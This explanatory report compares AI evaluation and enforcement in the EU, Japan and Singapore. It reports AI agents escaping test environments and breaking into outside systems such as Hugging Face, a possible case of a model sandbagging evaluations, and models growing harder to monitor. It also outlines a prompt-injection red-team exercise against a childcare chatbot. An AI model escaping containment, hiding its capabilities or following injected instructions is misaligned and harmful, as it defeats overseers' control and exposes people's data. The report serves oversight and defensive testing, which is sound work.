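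On 20 April the Commission adopts an access decision. By 4 May, the company must provide a version of the model without safeguards, a connection fast enough to run 20 attempts at once, and access to the reasoning the model writes before it acts. It must also stop logging the Commission's requests. The company provides only the connection its customers use, with every filter in place, and refuses to do more.

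The Commission opens proceedings over the missing access and sends its preliminary findings on 1 July. The company has until at least late July to reply. It argues that a version without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked, but the Commission finds that the company could have provided it securely on its own premises and that the refusal was intentional. The maximum fine is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

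This is higher than €15 million, so it is the maximum fine. The Commission might impose much less, especially if the company had given access to the model after a short delay. Under the lower tier in Christoph's account, the maximum for the same refusal would have been €200 million.

The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is higher. A start-up with turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Small providers face the largest possible fines relative to their turnover, although the Commission must still keep each fine proportionate.

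If the company had given full access, the office might have found that the model took over a simulated hospital network in eight of ten attempts. The Commission could then have asked for stronger safeguards. The company might have offered to restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted security firms, and the Commission could have made that promise binding. If the model had failed every attempt with good tools and a large budget, the office could have closed the matter, although ten failures would not prove that an attacker could never succeed.

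### What changed after the April consultation

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft, so readers can see what changed. Two of the more detailed responses came from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. CCIA Europe objected to the draft in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute mostly wanted stronger powers, and its head of European policy, Uuk (2026), made seven recommendations in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

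| Subject | March draft | What respondents wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months for complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of reply | 50 pages | CCIA Europe: exceptions for complex cases | 50 pages, no exception |
| Access | Up to employees' level | CCIA Europe: API first, deeper access as a last resort; Uuk: keep it | Kept, if appropriate to the test |
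| Logging | Disable and remove | CCIA Europe: delete the power; Uuk: keep it | Disable only |
| Objections to experts | No formal route | CCIA Europe: a right to object | Providers may send reasoned objections |
| Experts' interests | No compulsory declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Compulsory declaration, no duty to publish |
| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete; Uuk: allow them later too | Unchanged |
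| Results of evaluations | No duty to publish | Uuk: publish summaries | No duty to publish |

Industry won more time and a way to challenge experts, but it lost the argument over access. CCIA Europe objected that the draft went far beyond the Act, which mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". It feared for trade secrets and the security of the models. Uuk replied in effect that API access is not enough to answer some of the most important questions. He cited METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3, in which the evaluators acknowledged that they could not rule out deliberate underperformance by the model and had limited information for interpreting the results.

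That example supports deeper access for a model that may be hiding what it can do. It gives less support for employee-level access in every evaluation, which the final text does not grant because access has to suit the purpose. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked for a stricter limit that would allow only access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The association also complained that providers could not contest the terms before they had to comply.

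Logging was a harder question because both sides had a security argument. Uuk welcomed the power to restrict logging because providers might otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. CCIA Europe pointed out that the Act requires providers to protect powerful models against cyber attacks, and that logs help them detect intruders. It suggested controlled test environments that would keep the logs while protecting the test's confidentiality.

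The British institute's security staff caught the July 2026 incident by monitoring the test systems, which gives some support to CCIA Europe's concern. If a provider switches off its logs, the Commission's testers need equally good monitoring of their own. The final regulation limits the power to what is necessary for the evaluation but does not require a substitute for the missing logs.

CCIA Europe objected that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the main law lacks, and that EU law provides for interim measures against AI systems but not against general-purpose models. The Commission can answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model. But Article 93 does not mention acting on a prima facie finding, and the articles on which the regulation is based authorise only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A provider facing an interim ban would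 have a serious argument to take to court. CCIA Europe also doubted that interim measures could work for open-source models, and copies that people have already downloaded would indeed stay in use.

Uuk objected that the power is too narrow because it ends when formal proceedings begin, even though an investigation may take a long time and a risk may become urgent partway through. The Commission could still use Article 93 at that stage, which partly fills the gap. He also wanted explicit confirmation that the measures apply to models already on sale. The final wording neither mentions nor excludes them.

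As well as the right to object, the final rules on experts include the confidentiality and cybersecurity duties in Article 78 of the Act. The Commission extended these duties to the experts after CCIA Europe complained that the draft disregarded them. It kept the power to appoint members of the scientific panel as experts, despite the association's concern that someone who had helped to raise an alert about a model might then test it.

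The new declarations of interest partly meet Uuk's demands. He had noted that the European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for drug companies in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years. But he did not want equally strict rules for AI immediately, because so few people can evaluate these models. He proposed letting experts move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, then tightening the rules on past ties. He also proposed banning experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment. The final text includes neither the tighter rules nor the ban, so an expert could test a company's model and take a job there soon afterwards.

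The regulation also does not adopt several of his other recommendations. It does not link the length of an evaluation to the complexity of the model, and it does not expressly entitle the office to a version without safeguards, although the wide list of access levels probably covers one. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as a provider refused to comply, but does not state when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. It does not explicitly protect the identity of a company that complains about a model its own products depend on. The Commission also has no duty to publish even a summary of an evaluation, so the public may not learn what a test found, or that it took place.

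## What has the EU AI Office done with its powers so far?

The EU AI Office has so far used only one of its formal powers, the request for information. By early December 2026, four months after the powers took effect, the European Commission had not demanded access to a model under Article 92, opened proceedings against a provider or imposed a fine. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from Anthropic and OpenAI.

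The Commission may soon open proceedings against both companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it planned to do so in December, although the decision could slip to January.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The office's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The first requests for information go out |
| 9 October | Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
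| 6 November | The office sends both companies further questions about their escaped agents |
| 9 November | Virkkunen says that all the leading companies have answered the August questions on safety |
| Early December | The Commission is still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The office can examine publicly available models without an access decision, so it may have tested some even though it has made no such decision.

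### The days before enforcement

In July, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic revealed that its own models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, that Europe had met the OpenAI incident with "silence". But officials said that both companies had informed the Commission before going public and would send more details, according to Euronext. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

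In a letter, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would still fall within them.

The office also opened channels for information from people outside a company's management. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a whistleblower tool, a tool for complaints about AI systems and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report, for instance, that a company had left a failed test out of its model report, which the office would be unlikely to discover by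 reading the report.

### The August requests

The date of 24 August comes from Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests. The confusion probably arose from later announcements. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, and the Commission issued a statement on 1 September.

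The spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that more than 30 companies had received questions in two areas, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's briefing puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit Regnier's total better.

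The office sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of the material they used to train their models and had not joined its informal compliance dialogues. It asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. Anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, so the office needs no laboratory to check this.

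The safety questions are harder to check. Mondaq reports that they covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how independent evaluators test the models, and how companies monitor them once on the market. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. But the rule on independent evaluators is in the voluntary Code of Practice, not in Article 55, so Meta, which did not sign the Code, could argue that it meets its duties in another way.

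The office sent the requests along with guidance on how companies should have their models evaluated externally. Virkkunen told reporters that the most advanced models had become harder to assess and that evaluators needed a high level of expertise and enough time. The guidance could help settle what counts as "adequate" access and time, which the Code leaves open.

If a company's reply only named an outside evaluator, the office could not distinguish a serious test from a formality. Suppose a company gave a specialist firm three days to test the version that customers use, and the firm recommended a stronger filter. The office would need to know that the firm had only three days and limited access, and whether the company installed the filter.

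*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that by 9 November all the leading companies had answered the August questions on safety and the office was analysing the replies. The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the companies' testing met the office's expectations.

### What a "simple" request requires

Mätzler said the August letters were titled "Simple request for information" but thought they were less simple than the title suggested. Regnier also used the phrase when explaining why the Commission would not name the recipients.

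When the office investigates an AI system under its sole responsibility, such as a developer's own chatbot, it can send either a simple request or a request by formal decision. Mondaq's briefing explains that companies do not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine a company whose answer is incorrect or misleading.

The rules for models are stricter. A provider that ignores or misleadingly answers a request about its model, even an informally worded "simple" request, risks the same maximum fine as for any other infringement. For example, the Commission could fine a company for writing that outside testers had full access to a model when they had used only the public version, even if the test itself broke no rule.

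A request is not an accusation of infringement. The questions to Anthropic and OpenAI are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to an investigation, as AFP reported. Some other news reports, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, less accurately described them as an investigation.

### The questions about escaped agents

For more than a month the Commission refused to say who had received the requests. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. She also said that companies in China had received questions. The scientific panel held its special meeting on loss of control the same day. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations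 that evaluate models.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the attacks by the two companies' agents. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

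Accounts differ on when the office first formally asked about the incidents. Bloomberg's sources also say this happened in October. But Virkkunen's remarks quoted by Euronews about security, external evaluation and monitoring match the August questions. On 9 November, she told journalists in Lisbon that the office had sent specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. Her date is more reliable because she was describing her own officials' work three days later.

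In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen acknowledged that both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the law requires. But the office lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Any system of self-reporting has this weakness, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Questions about monitoring are useful because they concern whether the company would notice.

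### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market, so it does not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will have to address this objection. A Commission official answered in October that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico.

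This helps explain why the office asked which incidents had affected Europe. The Commission would find it harder to show an effect on the EU market if an agent had damaged only an American company's systems. Hugging Face is an American platform, so the official's example is open to dispute unless European users or businesses were affected.

The Act exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as evidence that the companies had assessed risks badly during their internal research. The case would then be more about the companies' preparations than the attacks. Both companies signed the Code of Practice, which covers development and use inside the company, so the Commission could compare what they did with what they had promised. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law's reach, and a court may have to decide how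 far the law applies.

Bloomberg reported that action against OpenAI and Anthropic could also increase tensions with the United States. In July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. The Commission has not given these tensions as a reason for waiting. Four months is not a long wait, and the office is still reading the first replies.

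### Who would run the tests?

Reports of the office's testing staff vary because they count different groups. In June, Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was gaining 38 more people to monitor AI companies.

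The 38 cannot all have been added to the safety unit, because with Virkkunen's 40 that would make about 78, and Politis counted only 71 people in the safety and compliance units together. The most reasonable estimate is therefore that about 40 people work on the risks of the most capable models and around 30 more work on compliance. Not all of them run tests, since someone must also read model reports, incident reports and replies to requests.

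The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who specialises in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The Commission announced his appointment when enforcement began. He is to support its work on model testing and evaluation, innovation and the adoption of AI. The Commission also lists him among the 60 members of the scientific panel, whose expertise ranges from cyber attacks to measuring the computing power used in training. A single adviser adds little capacity to run tests, though he can improve their design.

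The AI Office can hire contractors to supplement its own staff. The European Commission says that a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety includes a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. Outside specialists can supply skills that a small unit lacks, but the office still needs staff who can judge the quality of a contractor's tests.

### Secure places to test

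The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment, citing the German technology site Heise. In September, the Commission told reporters that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, but did not say which models it would test.

Such an environment has to prevent the model from being stolen and from causing harm outside the test. In May, journalists asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing in case it received access to a powerful model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions. The July incident at the British institute showed why a vague answer is not enough, since even an experienced public tester had failed to keep its agents away from real people. If the EU office tested a similar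 model in a poorly secured environment, it could cause the kind of incident it is now questioning companies about.

Until these environments are ready, the office could still test on a provider's premises or through a contractor. It would then depend on equipment that someone else controls, which matters most if the test is meant to check that provider's claims.

### Is the office too small?

The EU's whole AI safety unit has about 40 people. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, which is close to the number that the lead drafters of the Code recommended for the EU unit. About 10 companies received the safety questions, so the EU has roughly four people per company, even if they did no other work.

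Three non-profit organisations, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, sent an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as those about evaluation results or the amount of computing power used. They also call on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the letter.

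The Commission has responded to concerns about capacity by pointing to its wider resources. When a member of the European Parliament asked in the spring whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen cited the office's total staff of more than 140 and the support of the EU's cyber security agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Virkkunen also noted that access to models would become mandatory in August.

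That answer is somewhat persuasive. The British institute has to run its own tests because no law requires companies to share theirs, whereas the EU office can require providers to do most of the testing and explain it. Forty people may be enough to find a missing document, an unqualified evaluator or a test with too small a budget. But even with legal access, the office needs people who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and most of its 140 staff work outside the safety unit.

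The shortage matters most when a company's evidence looks sound but the office doubts the result. Virkkunen suggested in October that some companies' warnings about the dangers of AI could be part of their marketing, but insisted that a company should not sell a system it considers very dangerous. The office can ask a company to justify such a warning, or an assurance that its model is safe, but it may have to test the model itself to find out whether the claim is true.

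## How does Japan use evaluations without penalties?

Under Japan's main AI law, the government can ask a company about its AI system and advise it to make changes, but it cannot fine or otherwise punish a company that refuses. The Japan AI Safety Institute supports this system by giving companies guides and free software for testing their own products. The system may soon change, because in November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties for providers of the most powerful AI services.

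### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office summary *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for the law: Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the technology. The government therefore wanted one law to encourage AI and deal with its risks, in addition to the existing criminal code and industry-specific laws.

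According to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), only one of the Act's 28 articles in effect addresses companies. That article, Article 7, requires them to cooperate with the government's AI measures. Under Article 16, the government gathers information about AI, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and looks for ways to prevent such harm. It can then give companies guidance and advice.

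A company that ignores the government's questions may breach its duty to cooperate, but unlike in the EU, the breach costs it nothing directly.

One Asia Lawyers warns companies against ignoring AI regulation. The Act sets out general principles, and the government fills the gaps with guidelines. Companies may treat the guidelines as the expected standard of conduct even though no law requires them to.

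### Written questions to X

In January 2026 the government used this approach with the social network X, after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Straits Times' *Musk’s Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images* reported that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards and had sent it written questions about how it prevented such images.

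X had not responded by 16 January, according to The News International's *Japan launches probe into 'Grok AI' following global scrutiny over 'inappropriate' content* (2026). Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider legal measures if the situation did not improve.

Two days earlier xAI, which develops Grok, had announced that it was blocking users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Onoda also complained that people could still create such images after the change. Japan is X's largest market outside the United States, so the company had a commercial reason to satisfy the government. But Malaysia and Indonesia had restricted access to Grok, and authorities in Canada, California and the EU were investigating, so outsiders can't tell how much Japan's request contributed to the change.

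Written questions can show which safeguards a company claims to have, but not whether those safeguards work. The institute plans to give technical support to Article 16 investigations, including those into deepfakes and copyright infringement.

### Ten things to check

The institute works with five national research organisations. It defines AI safety broadly, covering fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, and its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* reflects this definition. The current version, 1.10 of March 2025, added material on systems that handle images and sound as well as text.

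The guide sets out ten perspectives from which to examine a system built on a language model. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) describes the desired state for each:

| Perspective | Desired state, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1. Toxic output | The system controls offensive language and information about terrorism or crime |
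| 2. Misinformation and manipulation | It has a way to check facts, and users make their own decisions |
| 3. Fairness and inclusion | Answers are free of harmful bias and easy for every user to understand |
| 4. High-risk and unintended use | People stay safe even if someone uses the system for another purpose |
| 5. Privacy | The protection suits the sensitivity of the data |
| 6. Security | Attackers cannot extract secrets, alter the system or shut it down |
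| 7. Explainability | People can confirm the grounds for an answer, as far as is technically reasonable |
| 8. Robustness | Output stays stable after hostile, garbled or mistaken input |
| 9. Data quality | The data are in good order and their history is on record |
| 10. Verifiability | People can check the system at every stage from training to use |

Suppose a town wants to test its childcare chatbot for misinformation, the second perspective. Its staff write 100 questions that parents might ask and take the correct answers from the town's rules. They put a mistake in some questions, such as the wrong application deadline, to see whether the chatbot corrects it. A second AI model marks the chatbot's answers, and staff check a sample of the marks.

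The chatbot answers 94 of 100 questions correctly. With so few questions, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%. If parents ask 20,000 questions a year, an error rate of 6% would mean 1,200 wrong answers. A wrong deadline may do more harm than wrong opening hours, because the family could lose a nursery place rather than just waste a trip.

The same perspective covers manipulation, so the staff would also check whether the chatbot pushes parents towards a particular nursery. The guide describes desired states but gives no pass mark, so the staff would then have to decide whether the results were good enough.

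The ten perspectives are mostly about whether a product behaves acceptably in use. They suit a town hall, bank or hospital that is buying or building an application. They are less useful for measuring a frontier model's hacking ability, which Zero Energy measures.

### Attacking the system on purpose

The Japan AI Safety Institute's second main guide, the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, is for companies that want to red team their own systems. In red teaming, testers act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The institute first published the guide in 2024. In March 2025 it added detailed procedures and a report from a trial on a prototype AI system, to show companies how to carry out an exercise.

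Such an exercise starts with planning. If the town's chatbot can read families' applications, the team might decide that the worst likely outcome is a leak of one family's income to another. It would then agree on which systems it may attack, set up a copy of the chatbot with applications from invented families, and name someone who can stop the test.

Next, the team designs specific attacks that could cause the feared outcome. A tester might upload a document with a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to reveal the previous applicant's details, which is called prompt injection. The team tries several versions and records exactly what it did and what the chatbot answered.

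Finally, the team reports the weaknesses, the town fixes them, and the team attacks again, this time hiding the instruction in English text or a picture.

Testers can get ideas from the institute's catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, which draws on academic papers. In January 2026 the institute also published a book on how to limit the damage when an AI system fails despite such precautions.

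### Free software and its first users

Many companies found the two guides hard to apply because they first had to turn general advice into test questions and data. In September 2025 the institute therefore released its AI Safety Evaluation Environment, a free, open-source tool with ready-made tests based on both guides. Companies can run it as it is or adapt the code and data.

A month later the institute set up a task force to try the tool and suggest improvements. Its members include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft. Mitsubishi Research Institute runs its secretariat. In the April 2026 report, the task force found problems with the tool and with the larger system of voluntary testing.

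The most important problem is the lack of clear thresholds. Without them, staff often don't know whether a result is good enough, which can delay a useful product. The task force proposed separating minimum standards from recommended ones and adjusting both to the risk. For example, a chatbot that suggests recipes could be allowed a higher error rate than one that answers questions about medicines. But members warned that thresholds are hard to validate, and that even people within one company may disagree about them.

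Companies also struggle to justify spending on testers and new defences, because the costs are easy to see but the benefit of a prevented accident is hard to put into a budget. The task force concluded that the institute should present testing as a way to adopt AI with confidence as well as a defence against harm.

The tool had too few ready-made data sets for different uses. Members wanted the tool to handle attacks that unfold over a long conversation, newer systems such as AI agents, and concerns specific to Japan. They also wanted companies to repeat tests when a supplier updates the underlying model, because the update can change an application even if its owner has not touched it.

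Another proposal was to have several AI models mark the same answer. If three models each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong about 2.8% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because models trained on similar material tend to make similar mistakes.

Legal experts and other advisers suggested that test results could help a company prove that it had taken reasonable care. If a customer sued over harmful advice from a chatbot, the company could show the court what it had tested and fixed. This would give companies a reason to test even without the threat of a fine. It could also reward companies for choosing easy tests, unless courts looked closely at what those tests measured.

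### Trials in hospitals and robotics

A hospital cannot use a general tool to find out which mistakes would harm patients. The institute therefore set up a working group in March 2025 to develop tests with the people who use AI in particular industries. More than 30 organisations take part.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes four subgroups. The healthcare and robotics subgroups write guides for their sectors. The other two work on problems common to all sectors, namely data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard).

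In fiscal 2025 the subgroups chose practical cases and ran trial evaluations. In fiscal 2026 and 2027 they are to refine the methods, build shared testing facilities and align the work with international standards.

Robotics shows why separate guides are useful. A person can ignore a chatbot's answer if it misunderstands an instruction, but a robot that makes the same mistake may move a heavy load into someone's path. Its testers therefore have to examine the machine and its surroundings as well as the model.

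### Has the institute tested a frontier model?

The institute has taken part in joint tests with institutes in other countries, but it has not published results from any test of a frontier model that it ran alone. Although JD Supra describes it as a body that assesses the safety of AI systems, particularly foundation models, the annual report of March 2026 lists evaluating the misuse of frontier AI only among the institute's plans. The institute would first build a facility where it could evaluate AI as a third party.

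In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. The institute's annual report describes the agreement as support for a trusted AI ecosystem and mentions neither special access to a model nor any test results. The agreement may have made testing possible, but it does not show that any took place.

The institute publishes its guides, software and test data, so outsiders can examine its methods more easily than those behind the British institute's most sensitive tests. The task force's members tried the tool, but the published summary lists the problems they found without giving scores for any product. Customers can therefore learn how a Japanese company might test its chatbot, but they can't find out how the chatbot performed unless the company publishes the results.

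### How voluntary guidance gains force

The institute's work reaches companies partly through the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the government's common guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issue the guidelines. The institute and the economy ministry run the study group that updates them, so the institute can bring what it learns from testing into each new version. The latest version, 1.2, came out in March 2026.

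Government purchasing could make following this advice a condition of selling to the government. In May 2025, Japan adopted a guideline on buying and using generative AI, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The government has since begun providing its own AI platform, GENAI, to 180,000 employees. JD Supra expects this programme to set basic requirements for suppliers, for example on security and record-keeping.

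The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) commits the government only to buying AI "appropriately" and does not require suppliers to pass the institute's tests. If a ministry did ask every bidder for a red-team report, a company without one could lose the contract, which might matter more to it than a small fine. This would not affect companies that do not want to sell to the government.

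Technical standards are a slower route. Experts from the institute help run the Japanese side of the international committee on AI standards, which is working on conformity assessment, testing methods and red teaming. They also chaired the committees that drafted two national standards, JIS Q 42005 and JIS Q 42006.

The AI Basic Plan, which the AI Promotion Act requires, sets the government's own tasks. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. It called for the institute to double its staff immediately and to evaluate AI models. The cabinet replaced the plan on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* linked the early revision to rapid technical change, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

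Under the second plan, the institute is to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, including their ability to carry out cyber attacks. The government also promised a mechanism for using the results in ministries' rules, guidelines and daily work. If the institute found that a new model could break into hospital systems, for example, the health ministry could change its security advice to hospitals. The plan does not specify how quickly a ministry must respond or whether it could disregard the finding.

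### The road to 200 staff

The institute had about 30 people in March 2026 and needs many more for this work, but the government's roadmap would take it only halfway to the prime minister's target of 200 by fiscal 2028. A working group discussed the expansion three times in February and March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) discussion paper *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). In the July plan, the government promises to recruit more technical specialists but sets no new target.

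The institute appears to have reorganised its secretariat. The March annual report describes six teams, none devoted mainly to evaluation, while July slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) show three, including an Evaluation and Research Team. The slides do not prove that the institute has new testers, and it has not published a later staff figure that would confirm the doubling.

Money alone may not solve the problem. AI specialists are scarce, and the institute says limits on civil servants' pay make them harder to hire. Its partner organisations also have different rules for handling information, which could slow work on a developer's confidential model.

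### Does cooperation work?

One argument for the voluntary approach is its speed. The institute revised both of its main guides within about a year of publishing them, and ministries can update the *AI Guidelines for Business* without parliament's approval.

Japan's experience gives some support to the British argument that companies are more open with testers who cannot fine them. Competitors such as NEC and Fujitsu discussed their difficulties in the same task force. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the members named in the report. The task force is therefore stronger evidence that companies will help improve a tool for their own products than that the leading foreign developers will submit their models for testing.

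Reputation can partly replace fines. JD Supra advises foreign companies that the main risk in Japan is failing to meet customers' expectations of trust and accountability. This pressure is strongest when the customer bears the risk. A hospital, for example, has good reason to ask for test results before it buys a diagnostic tool. The pressure is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with Grok, because she is not the customer and cannot take her business elsewhere.

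The government now doubts that cooperation is enough. In its November outline, it acknowledges that some AI providers did not cooperate with its inquiries, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026). It does not say how many, so the refusals may have been rare. Even so, a voluntary system works worst if the companies that refuse are hiding problems.

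### The proposed penalties

After deciding to strengthen the law, the government set up an expert group in October 2026, and by 11 November the group had a first draft with safety duties and enforceable orders, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

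The new duties would apply only to powerful services that could cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm or a specific danger of it. Cooperation would remain voluntary for everyone else.

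Enforcement would proceed in stages. The government would first recommend a correction, and could order one if the provider ignored the recommendation without good reason. A provider would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order or refused a demand for a report, so a poor test result would not lead directly to a fine.

The newspaper Nikkei put the maximum fine at ¥100 million, or about $627,000, although the official outline contains no figure. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, more than 20 times as much. A ¥100 million fine would be trivial for a leading AI company, so a public order might put more pressure on it than the fine.

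Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, said the rules were meant to ensure the government could get enough information about AI in an emergency, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The government plans to submit the bill to parliament's 2027 ordinary session after a public consultation.

The institute might carry out technical investigations under the new law, Infobae reported. But the government has not decided whether to let officials inspect a company's premises, and any such power would have limits to protect trade secrets. A power to demand reports would let the government ask how a company had tested its model, but the institute might still need the company's permission to check the answer with its own test.

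## How does Singapore turn application testing into rules and a market?

Singapore's main testing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, covers finished products and leaves the underlying models to others. IMDA, the telecommunications and media authority, and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, connect companies that build or use these products with private testing firms. The programme has no laboratory of its own, and under the rules in IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the testing firms run every test, either on their own systems or on the company's.

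The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons for testing applications. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk, so a model that is good enough for the helpdesk may not be good enough for the hospital. An application also connects the model to databases and other software, and each connection can fail.

### Who studies the models?

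The Singapore AI Safety Institute studies the models themselves. According to its *About Us* page, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the technical work, while IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments. The centre's S$50 million grant dates from 2022 and pays for all its research on digital trust, so it is not the institute's budget.

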